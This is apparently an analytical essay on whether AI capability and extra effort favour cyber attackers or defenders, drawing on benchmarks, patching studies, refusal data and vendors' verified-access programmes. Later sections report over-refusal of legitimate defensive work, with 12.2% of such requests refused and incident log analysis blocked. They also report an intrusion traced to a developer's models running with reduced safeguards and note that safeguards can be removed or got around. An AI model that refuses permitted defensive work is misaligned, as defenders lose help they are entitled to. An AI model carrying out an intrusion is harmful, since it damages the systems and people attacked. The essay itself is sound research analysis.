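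min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

Each side finds an average of one flaw per unit of effort, until none remain. If there are ten flaws and each side puts in 1, 5, 8 or 10 units of effort, the attacker expects 0.9, 2.5, 1.6 or 0 zero-days, respectively. Dividing these numbers by ten gives the probabilities in the table above.

Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Growing investment first lets the attacker exploit gaps in the defender's coverage, then lets the defender close them. By the same formula, to expect one zero-day, an attacker needs 2 units of effort against a defender who spends 5, and 10 against a defender who spends 9. If the defender spends more than 9, no amount of effort is enough.

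They found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a larger army can eventually cover a whole border. But more missiles on both sides probably help the attacker at every scale, because each interceptor may miss and a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them. Software follows the pattern only if it has a finite number of flaws and defenders can find nearly all of them. Mozilla's optimism about Firefox depends on the same condition.

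The model is also consistent with an older, more pessimistic argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who held that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws defenders find, so looking for them does little good. If defenders find one flaw in ten, he is nearly right, because attackers can still use nine-tenths of the flaws they discover. The dispute is then about what share of flaws AI already helps defenders find, and nobody knows how many flaws remain in a large program.

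Both models assume that the two sides search independently and that no new flaws appear. The search model also treats every flaw as equally easy to find and ignores costs. Garfinkel and Dafoe allow for unequal effort, but they treat everyone with an interest in fixing the software as a single defender, and they count zero-days rather than damage. Their formula doesn't count attacks on flaws that the defender knows about but hasn't yet repaired. They also apply all the effort in one round, although they suspect that several rounds would produce the same pattern.

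### When both sides find the same flaws

Independence is the easiest of these assumptions to check, and it looks wrong for AI searches. In the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that people report about a third of Samba's valid security bugs more than once. In the same discussion, Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same Linux kernel flaws within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

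Garfinkel and Dafoe anticipated that automated tools might make discoveries overlap more, and showed that this would favour defenders. Suppose each side finds half of all flaws. If the searches are independent, the attacker can use 25% of the flaws. If the defender has already fixed 80% of whatever the attacker finds, the figure drops to 10%. But overlap helps defenders only if their fix comes first. Until then, if several people have found a flaw within a week, an attacker may well have found it too.

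Duplicate reports don't show what share of the flaws defenders have found. Duplicates would be common if searchers had found most of the flaws, but also if they kept finding the same easy ones.

Controlled tests suggest that separate searches of the same code find many of the same flaws, but not all. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the security company Snyk ran models five times on the same code. Of the 158 flaws from its own scanner's list that the models found at least once, 134 turned up in all five runs. Because a conventional scanner had already found those flaws, they may be easier to find than the ones attackers prize. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten less advanced models could rediscover 95 publicly disclosed flaws that AI had originally found in real software. Four passes over the code found about 12 to 20 more flaws per model than one pass did. Spreading the passes across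 different models found still more, because the models missed only some of the same flaws. A defender who relies on one model can therefore miss flaws that an attacker finds with another.

### Defences that attackers adapt to

Search models fit a maintainer with a copy of the code better than a company defending a live network. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models the company's case. In its model, the odds of a break-in equal the starting odds times the strength of the attacker's tools, divided by one plus the effective strength of the defence. The attacker's investment both strengthens the attack and weakens the defence, for example when the attacker uses it to learn how to evade a detector.

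To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a defence with an effective strength of 4 holds the chance of a break-in to about 5%. If the attacker's tools become twice as strong, the chance rises to 9%. If the attacker also learns to evade half of the defence, it rises to 14%.

Bono thinks defenders could reduce this effect by attacking their own systems first, as Zhuo and colleagues recommend, but couldn't eliminate it, because an attacker adapts immediately while a defender must turn each finding into a change that doesn't break a working system. Bono assumes that attackers' investment erodes defences, so the model illustrates this disadvantage without proving that it exists. In the model, having more systems to protect is no longer a disadvantage if signs of an attack on one system help to detect attacks on all the others. Some of those signs appear only on other companies'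 networks, so a defender can't obtain them just by buying a better AI model or more tokens.

### When new flaws keep arriving

Whether defenders can find every flaw also depends on how quickly new ones appear. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models flaws as a queue, which they leave when a defender patches them or an attacker exploits them. In one example, AI quadruples the rates of arrival, attack and patching. The typical number of open flaws stays the same, but successful exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time.

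Attackers still reach the same share of flaws first, but they do four times the damage because four times as many flaws are found. If the stock of flaws were fixed, the same speed-up would let both sides find them all sooner without raising the total number of exploits. The example therefore applies where AI keeps adding flaws to software, or keeps uncovering them from a supply too large to exhaust. Garfinkel and Dafoe's long-run case for defenders requires the opposite, that defenders find a large majority of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

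## Whether extra effort pays off equally in attack and defence

The reply that defenders have the same tools assumes that those tools help defence as much as attack. Extra attempts are useful only if someone can tell which ones worked, and this is easier for some tasks than for others. An attacker knows an exploit worked because it gets them in. A defender may not notice that a patch leaves the flaw open or breaks something else, or that a report on a break-in is wrong.

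### Why checking limits what extra attempts can add

The sampling formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, leaves out the work of picking the successful attempt. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes overall success as the chance that a correct answer exists among the attempts, multiplied by the chance of selecting it. The checker that selects it may be a set of software tests, a vote among the attempts, or another model acting as judge.

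Suppose the checker passes every right answer but also passes a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the operator submits one of the passed answers at random. The chance of submitting a right answer after k attempts is

(p / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k), where s = p + f × (1 − p)

Here s is the chance that any one attempt passes the check, rightly or wrongly. As k grows, success levels off at p / s, the share of passed answers that are right. If the checker never makes a mistake, s equals p and the formula is the same as the sampling formula. For a model that is right 5% of the time, it gives these results:

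| Attempts | Checker passes no wrong answers | Passes 1 in 100 | Passes 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 22% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 59% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 84% | 34% |

The quality of the checker matters a great deal to someone who makes a hundred attempts but hardly at all to someone who makes five, so any difference between attack and defence should appear mainly when people put in a lot of effort.

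Experiments on mathematics problems show how large the loss can be. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older open-weight model, produced at least one correct answer to 98% of the problems when sampled 10,000 times on each. Iyengar reports that choosing the model's most common answer was correct only about 43% of the time. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains that if the most common answer to a problem is wrong, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to be chosen.

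Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On one mathematics test, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight model judges. The exact figures won't carry over to security work, and McFadyen and colleagues found that the value of feedback varies a lot between tasks. But an attacker who can test every exploit is in the first column of the table, and the question for defenders is which column each kind of defensive work belongs in.

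### Finding flaws, fixing them and investigating break-ins

Searching one's own code for flaws belongs in or near the first column, at least when a flaw has a visible effect, such as a crash, because a maintainer can test suspected exploits on a private copy just as an attacker can.

Patches are harder to check, because a bad patch can block the original exploit and still pass the program's usual tests. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 11 AI agents to patch 213 flaws in C and C++ programs, each supplied with an input that triggered a crash. They chose flaws whose proper fix lay outside the functions named in the crash report, and altered the code so that agents couldn't copy a fix from their training data.

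On average, 83.1% of the patches stopped the original crash, but the agents solved only 45.3% of the tasks. A task counted as solved only if the patch also withstood related crashing inputs and the program behaved the same on ordinary inputs as a version that people had repaired. Most often, the agents failed because they added a check at the point of the crash without fixing the cause. Some deleted the feature that contained the flaw.

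Shen and colleagues then raised the spending cap for three of the agents from $5 to $25 per task. The best agent's success rate rose from 59.2% to 61.5%, and the other two gained 1.4 and 2.3 points. At $25, each agent hit the cap on at most 1.4% of tasks, so the agents were almost always stopping by themselves. They probably stopped because the crash had gone away and they took this as success. If so, a bigger budget won't help much until they have a better way to tell whether a fix worked. The experiment tested only longer runs, so it doesn't rule out larger gains from repeated attempts or fine-tuning. The tasks were also designed to expose superficial fixes, so agents would probably do better on a typical flaw.

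Maintainers can get a better signal of whether a patch is correct by checking it in more ways. *SoK* (2026) reviews the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA in which automated systems found and patched software flaws. Reviewers manually checked patches that had passed every automatic check and found that 38% and 46% of those from two baseline agents were wrong, compared with 16% to 21% for the most accurate competition systems. The more accurate systems tested patches on several crashing inputs, ran the patched program on many random inputs, or had a model review the patch. *ATLANTIS* (2025) describes the system that produced the most correct patches in the final, and reports that even this system received credit for only 31 of the 42 flaws for which it submitted plausible patches.

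A maintainer also needs a working exploit to check a patch properly. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) examined automatically generated security patches and found that 24.8% were fully correct, while another 10.3% kept the program working but left the flaw open. The latter would pass ordinary tests. Better exploit-writing therefore helps maintainers as well as attackers, though an exploit can't show that a patch has preserved everything users rely on. Shen and colleagues could check this only because they already had a correct repair for comparison, which a maintainer facing a new flaw doesn't have.

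Investigating an intrusion is the hardest of the three to check. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) broke into ten cloud servers and gave models a copy of each disk, along with the alerts from a security product. The models had to report what had happened and write a repair plan. There is no flag to submit in this task, so security experts wrote 280 checkpoints, and three other models judged whether the reports met them.

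The best of 23 models, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4%, and no model found and fixed everything on any server. The models followed up alerts well but often missed traces that no alert pointed to. They averaged 58.8% on detecting persistence mechanisms, which are hidden ways for an intruder to get back in. A company investigating a real break-in has no list of checkpoints, so if the model misses a back door, nothing prompts it to keep looking, even if it has budget left.

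AI can still be very useful to investigators. According to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reported that a language model had helped it reconstruct an intrusion in hours instead of days. That gain came from using a model at all, and it doesn't show whether spending ten times as much on the model would have made the reconstruction more accurate.

### A larger budget for hacking and for investigation

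In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) made the most direct comparison so far of what extra spending adds in attack and defence. They ran the same models in the same agent framework, changing only the tools, on 39 capture-the-flag challenges from Cybench, a public set, and 31 questions from Boss of the SOC, a public investigation exercise. In the exercise, the agent searches a company's security logs to reconstruct a website defacement and a ransomware infection. Each model attempted every task three times.

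To measure the effect of budget, the researchers took finished runs, most of them capped at $2.10, and counted any that cost more than $0.80 as failures. The resulting drop in score shows how much spending above $0.80 added. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 points on hacking and 2.6 on investigation, as expected if hacking benefits more from extra effort. But GPT-5.5 gained more on investigation (6.9 points) than on hacking (2.6).

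Starting scores explain much of this reversal. At $0.80, GPT-5.5 already scored 91.5% on hacking, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91.3% on investigation, so neither could gain much more there. Dividing each gain by the points the model was still missing at $0.80 gives a fairer comparison:

| Model | Hacking score at $0.80 | Gain | Share of missing points gained | Investigation score at $0.80 | Gain | Share of missing points gained |
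|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 2.6 | 31% | 74.1% | 6.9 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 18.8 | 42% | 91.3% | 2.6 | 30% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 10.3 | 43% | 73.0% | 0.0 | 0% |

By this measure, GPT-5.5 gained about equally from extra spending on both tasks, and the difference for Claude Opus 4.8 was modest. Only DeepSeek v4 Flash clearly gained on hacking alone. Kassianik and colleagues reran it on the investigation questions with the budget doubled from $2.10 to $4.20. It made about 500 more tool calls, for a total of 4,938, and its score rose by 0.9 points, well within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.8 had scored much higher with 603 calls. The researchers argue that extra money in a hacking challenge pays for more exploration and recovery from false starts, whereas in an investigation it often pays for more searches after the agent has overlooked the crucial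 evidence.

A fourth model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, gained 4.0 points on investigation. Its hacking runs had a cap of $0.75, so they can't show what spending above $0.80 would have added.

The investigation exercise has also been public since 2017, and some models seem to have memorised the answers. GPT-5.5 scored 54.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50.0% when given only the question and no tools. A model that has memorised an answer doesn't need a large budget to find it, so memorisation may have hidden some of the benefit of extra spending. Cybench is public too, so memorisation may also have affected its scores.

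Other features of the exercise probably made extra spending look more useful than it would be in practice, because they gave agents help that a real investigator doesn't get. Agents learned when an answer was wrong and then received a hint. For 23 of the 31 questions, they also received findings from earlier in the case.

Only three models had usable results on both tasks, which is too few to conclude that defence gains less from extra effort. Their results do suggest that no single ratio between gains in attack and gains in defence will hold for every model. The budgets also rose less than threefold, from $0.80 to $2.10, whereas AISI's hacking tests covered a much wider range. Nobody has yet published a comparable test of defensive work over that wider range.

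Using more tokens does not always improve hacking performance either. In a joint testing exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached its token limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but raising the limit substantially made almost no difference.

### Attack and defence on the same machines

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested AI agents attacking and defending at the same time in 23 matches. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable computers, and each team ran one agent to protect its own machine and another to break into its opponent's. All the agents used the model Claude Sonnet 4. The attacking agents broke into the opposing machine in 28.3% of the 46 attempts, while the defending agents patched at least one flaw in 54.3%.

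That apparent advantage for defence disappeared when the researchers tightened the definition of success. Defenders patched a flaw and also kept every service running in only 23.9% of cases. When success also required keeping intruders out, the figure fell to 15.2%. Agents often broke things while patching, for example by changing remote-login settings unrelated to the flaw. An agent that checks only whether the flaw is gone won't notice such damage, so the result fits the problem with patches that Shen and colleagues found.

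Neither of the stricter rates differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%, but this doesn't show that the two sides were equal. There were so few matches that the true difference between break-ins and patches that kept services running could be anywhere from 14 points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'. Defenders started with full administrator access to their own machine, while attackers had only the other machine's address. Under the strictest measure, defenders also got credit when the opposing agent failed to find a way in.

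Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025. The matches lasted only 15 minutes, which cut off attacks that needed several steps, and only one team gained full control of its opponent's machine. A longer match could have helped attackers finish, or given defenders time to repair the services they had broken. Balassone and colleagues didn't vary the time or the budget, so their results concern each side's starting ability and can't show which side would gain more from extra effort. Some of them work for the company that makes the agent software they used, and they conclude that defenders should adopt it.

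### Whether discovery is the bottleneck

Once they have found a flaw, the attacker has to exploit it and the maintainer has to repair it. In simplified form:

*attacker's success = chance of finding the flaw × chance of exploiting it*

*maintainer's success = chance of finding the flaw × chance of repairing it*

If extra effort doubles the chance of finding the flaw and does not change the second step, both sides succeed twice as often. If it mainly improves exploitation, attackers gain more, although maintainers can also confirm more easily which reports are real. How much each side gains therefore depends on which step limits it.

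EVMbench separately scores how well AI agents detect, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec released the test in February 2026 and concluded that finding flaws is the bottleneck. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports that the best agent in the original test detected 45.6% of 120 flaws and exploited 72.2% of a selected subset. Hints about the flaw raised one agent's exploitation score from 65.2% to 95.7%, and GPT-5.2 repaired 90.2% of flaws when told which mechanism was broken. If agents can exploit and repair most flaws once they know where to look, extra effort in the search should help both attackers and defenders.

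Peng and colleagues doubted that this would hold outside the test, because the flaws came from old public audits that the models could have seen in training. They collected 22 real thefts from smart contracts that happened after the models were released. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws behind the thefts it was graded on. Five agents then had up to six hours per incident to carry out a profitable attack on a copy of the blockchain from just before the theft. All 110 attempts failed, although people had exploited every one of these flaws. Agents didn't understand how a contract interacted with others, gave up after failed transactions, or couldn't put together the necessary sequence of loans and transfers.

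These results suggest that discovery limits attackers on familiar kinds of flaw, while exploitation limits them on complicated live systems. On those systems, better detection would favour maintainers, who can repair a flaw that no model can yet exploit. But they would first have to separate real flaws from false alarms without a working exploit as proof. The detection scores in both studies ignore false alarms, so they overstate how useful an agent's report would be. The zero also comes from models from early 2026, and current ones might sometimes succeed.

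Peng and colleagues also have some evidence on how extra effort affects detection and exploitation, and it doesn't suggest that attackers gain more. Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased detection from 24.2% to 28.3%, while exploitation fell from 37.5% to 29.2%. A different scaffold raised detection in five of six comparisons, by up to five points. Most of these figures come from a single trial, so the fall in exploitation may be chance.

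An earlier test, *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), found a much larger effect from scaffolding. It used 40 flaws in 25 real software systems, and companies had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485 for each flaw. Given up to three attempts per task, the best agents detected 12.5% of the flaws, exploited 67.5% and patched 90%. The detection figure is lower than EVMbench's partly because an agent had to write a working exploit for a flaw nobody had described to it, whereas EVMbench accepts a written report.

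Two of the models ran both in a commercial coding tool and in a simpler agent that the researchers had built:

| Model and scaffold | Detected | Exploited | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, simple agent | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |
| o3, OpenAI's Codex | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple agent | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Code | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |

Switching to the coding tool raised o3's patching score by 55 points and its exploitation score by 10. The same switch raised Claude's patching score by 27.5 points but lowered its exploitation score by 10. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tools for reading and editing files help with patches but add needless complexity when an agent is writing an exploit. The simple agent also had tighter limits on how much it could read and write at each step, so the tools weren't the only difference between the two setups. Still,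 this kind of elicitation clearly helped the defensive task more.

The patching scores are probably too high. Each patch only had to stop one known exploit and pass the available tests, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some patches may have left part of the flaw open or broken something the tests didn't cover. The models are also from early 2025. But because companies build coding tools to repair software, maintainers may keep getting good patching scaffolds ready-made, while attackers have to adapt theirs.

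BountyBench also suggests a more thorough way to search for flaws that either side could use. Agents found more flaws when told which general kind of weakness to look for, and the total value of the flaws they detected nearly doubled, from $9,700 to $18,705. Software engineers recognise fewer than 1,000 kinds of weakness, so a maintainer or an attacker could run the model once for each. Discovery is the only step where the evidence gives little reason to expect the same effort to help one side more than the other.

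### Biology

Biological weapons raise a different problem for the argument that hidden capability helps both sides. The concern is that a model might help someone produce or spread a dangerous pathogen. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

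A software maintainer who runs the same search for vulnerabilities as an attacker gets a list of things to fix, but biology has no equivalent. If extra effort elicits better advice on making a pathogen, a public-health agency that asks the same questions doesn't get a vaccine. The agency's work is to develop vaccines and treatments, detect outbreaks early, and screen orders for dangerous genetic material. Models can help with all of these tasks, but the tasks require different abilities from making a pathogen, so better elicitation on one set of tasks may not improve the other.

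The defender's work also includes slow steps that more computation can't speed up. A model might propose a hundred vaccine designs in an afternoon, but people still have to make them, test them for safety and effectiveness, then manufacture and deliver the best one. In the terms of Iyengar's formula, the hundred may include correct answers, but checking them takes laboratory work and clinical trials, so doubling the number of designs helps little if laboratories can test only three.

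Would-be attackers have trouble checking answers too. Unlike a hacking challenge, a biology question has no flag to confirm that a chatbot's answer is right, and a novice may not be able to tell good advice from bad. Larger token budgets may therefore help less than they do in hacking, as was the case on the medical test HealthBench. But an expert can judge answers without an automatic signal, and someone who retrains an open-weight model could gain in ways that can't be measured by increasing the token budget. Defenders can't cancel out any gains attackers make by putting more effort into running the same model.

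Screening comes closest to the software case. A company that sells synthetic DNA could use a model to look for dangerous orders that its checks would miss, then improve the checks. That would protect only against attackers who have to buy from a company that screens.

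## Who can reach a model's full capability

Extra effort helps only if the model complies with the request. A model may be able to write an exploit but refuse to write one for a particular user. This creates a second gap, between what the model can do and what it will do for that user.

Developers train models to decline certain requests, and many also run classifiers, separate programs that read a conversation and block whatever looks dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company sells the same underlying model as both Claude Mythos 5.2, which only vetted users can have, and Claude Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards and is on general sale. The hacking scores that Anthropic publishes come from Mythos, so an ordinary customer can't match them and has a negative elicitation gap on hacking tasks.

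### How much refusals change a score

Kassianik and colleagues also counted refusals in their comparison of hacking and investigation. Claude Fable 5, an earlier public version, refused all 117 hacking runs (39 challenges, three attempts each) before using any tool. It refused at some point in only 5 of the 93 investigation runs, and still scored 88.4%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of the 117 hacking runs and solved the other 11, for a score of 9.4%. After the researchers' account passed the first level of OpenAI's verification, Sol scored 87.2% on the same challenges.

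| Model | Hacking, before verification | Hacking, after | Investigation, before | Investigation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 85.5% | 92.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 72.6% | 83.7% | 71.2% |

Kassianik and colleagues warn that this was not a controlled comparison. Both the date and the account's status changed, and OpenAI may have changed its systems in between. The other columns support the warning. Verification shouldn't make a model worse at reading security logs, yet all three models lost 12 to 14 points on investigation. Luna, which had refused only 10 hacking runs, also got worse at hacking.

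Even so, Sol's refusals must have fallen sharply, because it solved 87.2% of the runs and so can't have refused more than 15 of them. It's unclear how much of the fall was due to verification. The researchers ended each run at the first refusal, so a user who kept trying might have scored higher than 9.4% with the unverified account.

### Refusals that defenders run into

Defenders have to talk about attacks, so their requests often look like an attacker's. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from an American college competition in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate defensive purpose, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting answers too vague to act on as refusals. The refusal rate was 43.8% for hardening a system against attack and 34.3% for analysing malware. The models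 refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

Telling the model that the work was authorised seemed to make refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers reworded refused requests to leave out the claim, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, though part of that drop may come from asking again. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to treat such claims as a trick. There is some reason to distrust the claims, since an attacker can type the same sentence. A developer that wants to treat defenders and attackers differently has to check who they are outside the conversation.

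The three models in the study date from 2024, so its percentages are a poor guide to current models. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were still getting high refusal rates from the leading models.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that during a break-in, the company's staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log inside the company. In the student competition, by contrast, log analysis was the only kind of task that met no refusals. Evidently, a kind of request that is generally harmless can still trigger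 a classifier when it includes real evidence.

The intruder did not have this problem. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attack had come from its own models during an evaluation. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that those models were running with reduced safeguards. This was an extreme case, because few criminals have access to a leading developer's models set to refuse fewer requests.

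Hugging Face's chief executive told Fortune (2026) that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". The company's business is sharing such models, so it has an interest in that conclusion. In its disclosure, the company advises defenders to have a capable open-weight model tested and ready before an incident, but it doesn't argue against safeguards on commercial models.

### How developers give defenders a lead

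Anthropic and OpenAI both use verified access, relaxing a model's refusals for users whose identity and purpose they have checked. Anthropic started by keeping Claude Mythos Preview off the market. In April 2026, it gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that about 200 groups had access by June.

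The aim was to let these defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. In May, Anthropic called this an "asymmetric advantage" for the most important defenders. It also conceded that no company, including itself, yet had safeguards strong enough for such a model to be released to the public.

Access is now much wider. Since October, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers, which all include Mythos models but differ in what the safeguards allow.

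| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

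Glasswing members move to the Specialized tier. Anthropic warns that approved users may still meet some refusals for work their tier allows.

Some customers can get Mythos's results without using the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning product that runs Mythos on a business customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't give the model instructions, so they can't ask it for an exploit.

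OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what users gain at each of three levels of access to GPT-5.5. In the first example, a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in order to test a fix. The standard version refuses, while the version for verified defenders writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. In the second, the user wants to run the exploit against a live address. The version for verified defenders refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which has the most restricted access, carries out the test.

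OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber wasn't meant to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5, and that its training mainly made it more permissive. A user who moved up a level therefore mainly gained permission. This is valuable to maintainers, who need a working exploit to check a patch properly.

OpenAI reorganised the scheme in August. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes a Daybreak Blue tier for defensive work and a Daybreak Red tier that also allows offensive work. In November the company introduced a more capable security model, which it describes in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that only a few approved customers would have it at first.

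### Who is left out

Anthropic lets anyone, verified or not, use its public models to look for flaws in their own source code and patch known ones. The safeguards are more likely to interrupt malware analysis and exploit testing. Independent researchers and volunteer maintainers can apply for Defense Access with a paid account and a government photo ID.

The higher tiers are harder for small organisations to reach. A small testing firm without an established accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent report or client reference. A clinic or town council with no security staff may have nobody to apply for access, or to use it if it were granted. Many such organisations depend on outside security firms, but a firm's own approval doesn't cover work for its clients. Anthropic requires separate approval for each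 service and doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers instruct the model themselves.

The developers' choices also affect competition among security firms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

Governments can cut off access. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, even someone living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning. Anthropic restored Fable internationally on 1 July with tighter safeguards, but at first it restored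 Mythos only to approved American institutions and certain trusted partners.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency was about to join Glasswing. According to National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access*, Anthropic then told the agency it would not get access.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, so approval still depends partly on Washington. Anthropic also considers the country's legal environment and the risk that somebody could divert the model or force a user to hand over access. Allied governments have other routes to access. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. Even honest defenders have to find another model if neither company trusts their country.

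### The open-weight alternative

Attackers don't have to apply for verification. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, and determined users sometimes get around the safeguards on closed models too. Retraining may not be necessary. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash scored 86.4% on the hacking challenges without refusing once. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 86.3%. Both scores were within a percentage point of GPT-5.6 Sol's score after verification.

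Those challenges are too easy to separate the best models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a harder comparison from July 2026, in which AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 against leading closed models. One test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In AISI's 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six or seven times.

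The lag is therefore short by one measure. AISI published its results for Mythos Preview, the first model to finish that network, in April, and an open-weight model finished it about three months later. Open-weight models look further behind at writing reliable exploits against a modern browser. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*.

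AISI and its American counterpart turned off the closed models' system-level safeguards for the test, so the comparison shows what a fully trusted user would get. An unverified user would get much less from the closed models, and may find a weaker model more useful if it completes tasks that the closed models refuse.

Defenders can also download open-weight models, but the supply may not be reliable. Several of the best are Chinese, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China could restrict future releases, as the United States restricted Anthropic's.

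### What defenders know that attackers don't

Even with the same model, the two sides don't give it the same material to work with. Depending on their role, defenders may have several things that attackers often lack:

- **Source code.** The maker of a commercial program can give a model the original code, while an attacker may have only the compiled version, which is harder to analyse. Open-source software offers no such advantage.
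- **Internal records.** A system's owner may have network diagrams, configuration files, past bug reports and activity logs. These can tell a model where to look, much as hints about a flaw raised the exploitation scores in EVMbench.
- **Test copies.** An owner can build a replica of a live network, let a model attack it, and reset it after each failure.
- **Lawful computing power.** A company can openly rent a large cluster or sign a contract with a developer. A criminal who does so leaves records and may lose the account.

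Test copies matter most for elicitation because they let the owner of a live network try repeatedly and see clearly whether each attempt worked, which an intruder can't do. But attackers can also make test copies of software that anyone can download. A company may not have an up-to-date list of its own machines, let alone a replica of its network, and the owner of a hospital network usually doesn't have the source code of the products running on it.

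### Which side the access gap favours

Closed models favour approved defenders, who get most of the model's ability while unapproved attackers get refusals. Defenders without approval can be at a disadvantage, especially during an incident, when even a two-day review is too slow. They may get the same refusals as an attacker using a closed model, and they gain nothing over an attacker using an open-weight one.

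Open-weight models give everyone the same access. This helps attackers more than approved defenders, who already had better access, but it also helps defenders whom the developers have not approved. The remaining difference between the two sides is that defenders know their own systems, which is a large advantage on a private network and a small one in open-source code.

The simple search model, a × (1 − d), can show what a lead is worth. Suppose a closed model finds 80% of the flaws in a program, and the best open-weight model finds 50% now and 80% a few months later. The attacker uses the open-weight model. If the searches are independent and the maintainer fixes everything it finds in time, the attacker can use this share of the flaws:

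| What the maintainer runs | Open-weight model finds 50% | Open-weight model finds 80% |
|---|---|---|
| The closed model | 10% | 16% |
| The same open-weight model as the attacker | 25% | 16% |
| No model | 50% | 80% |

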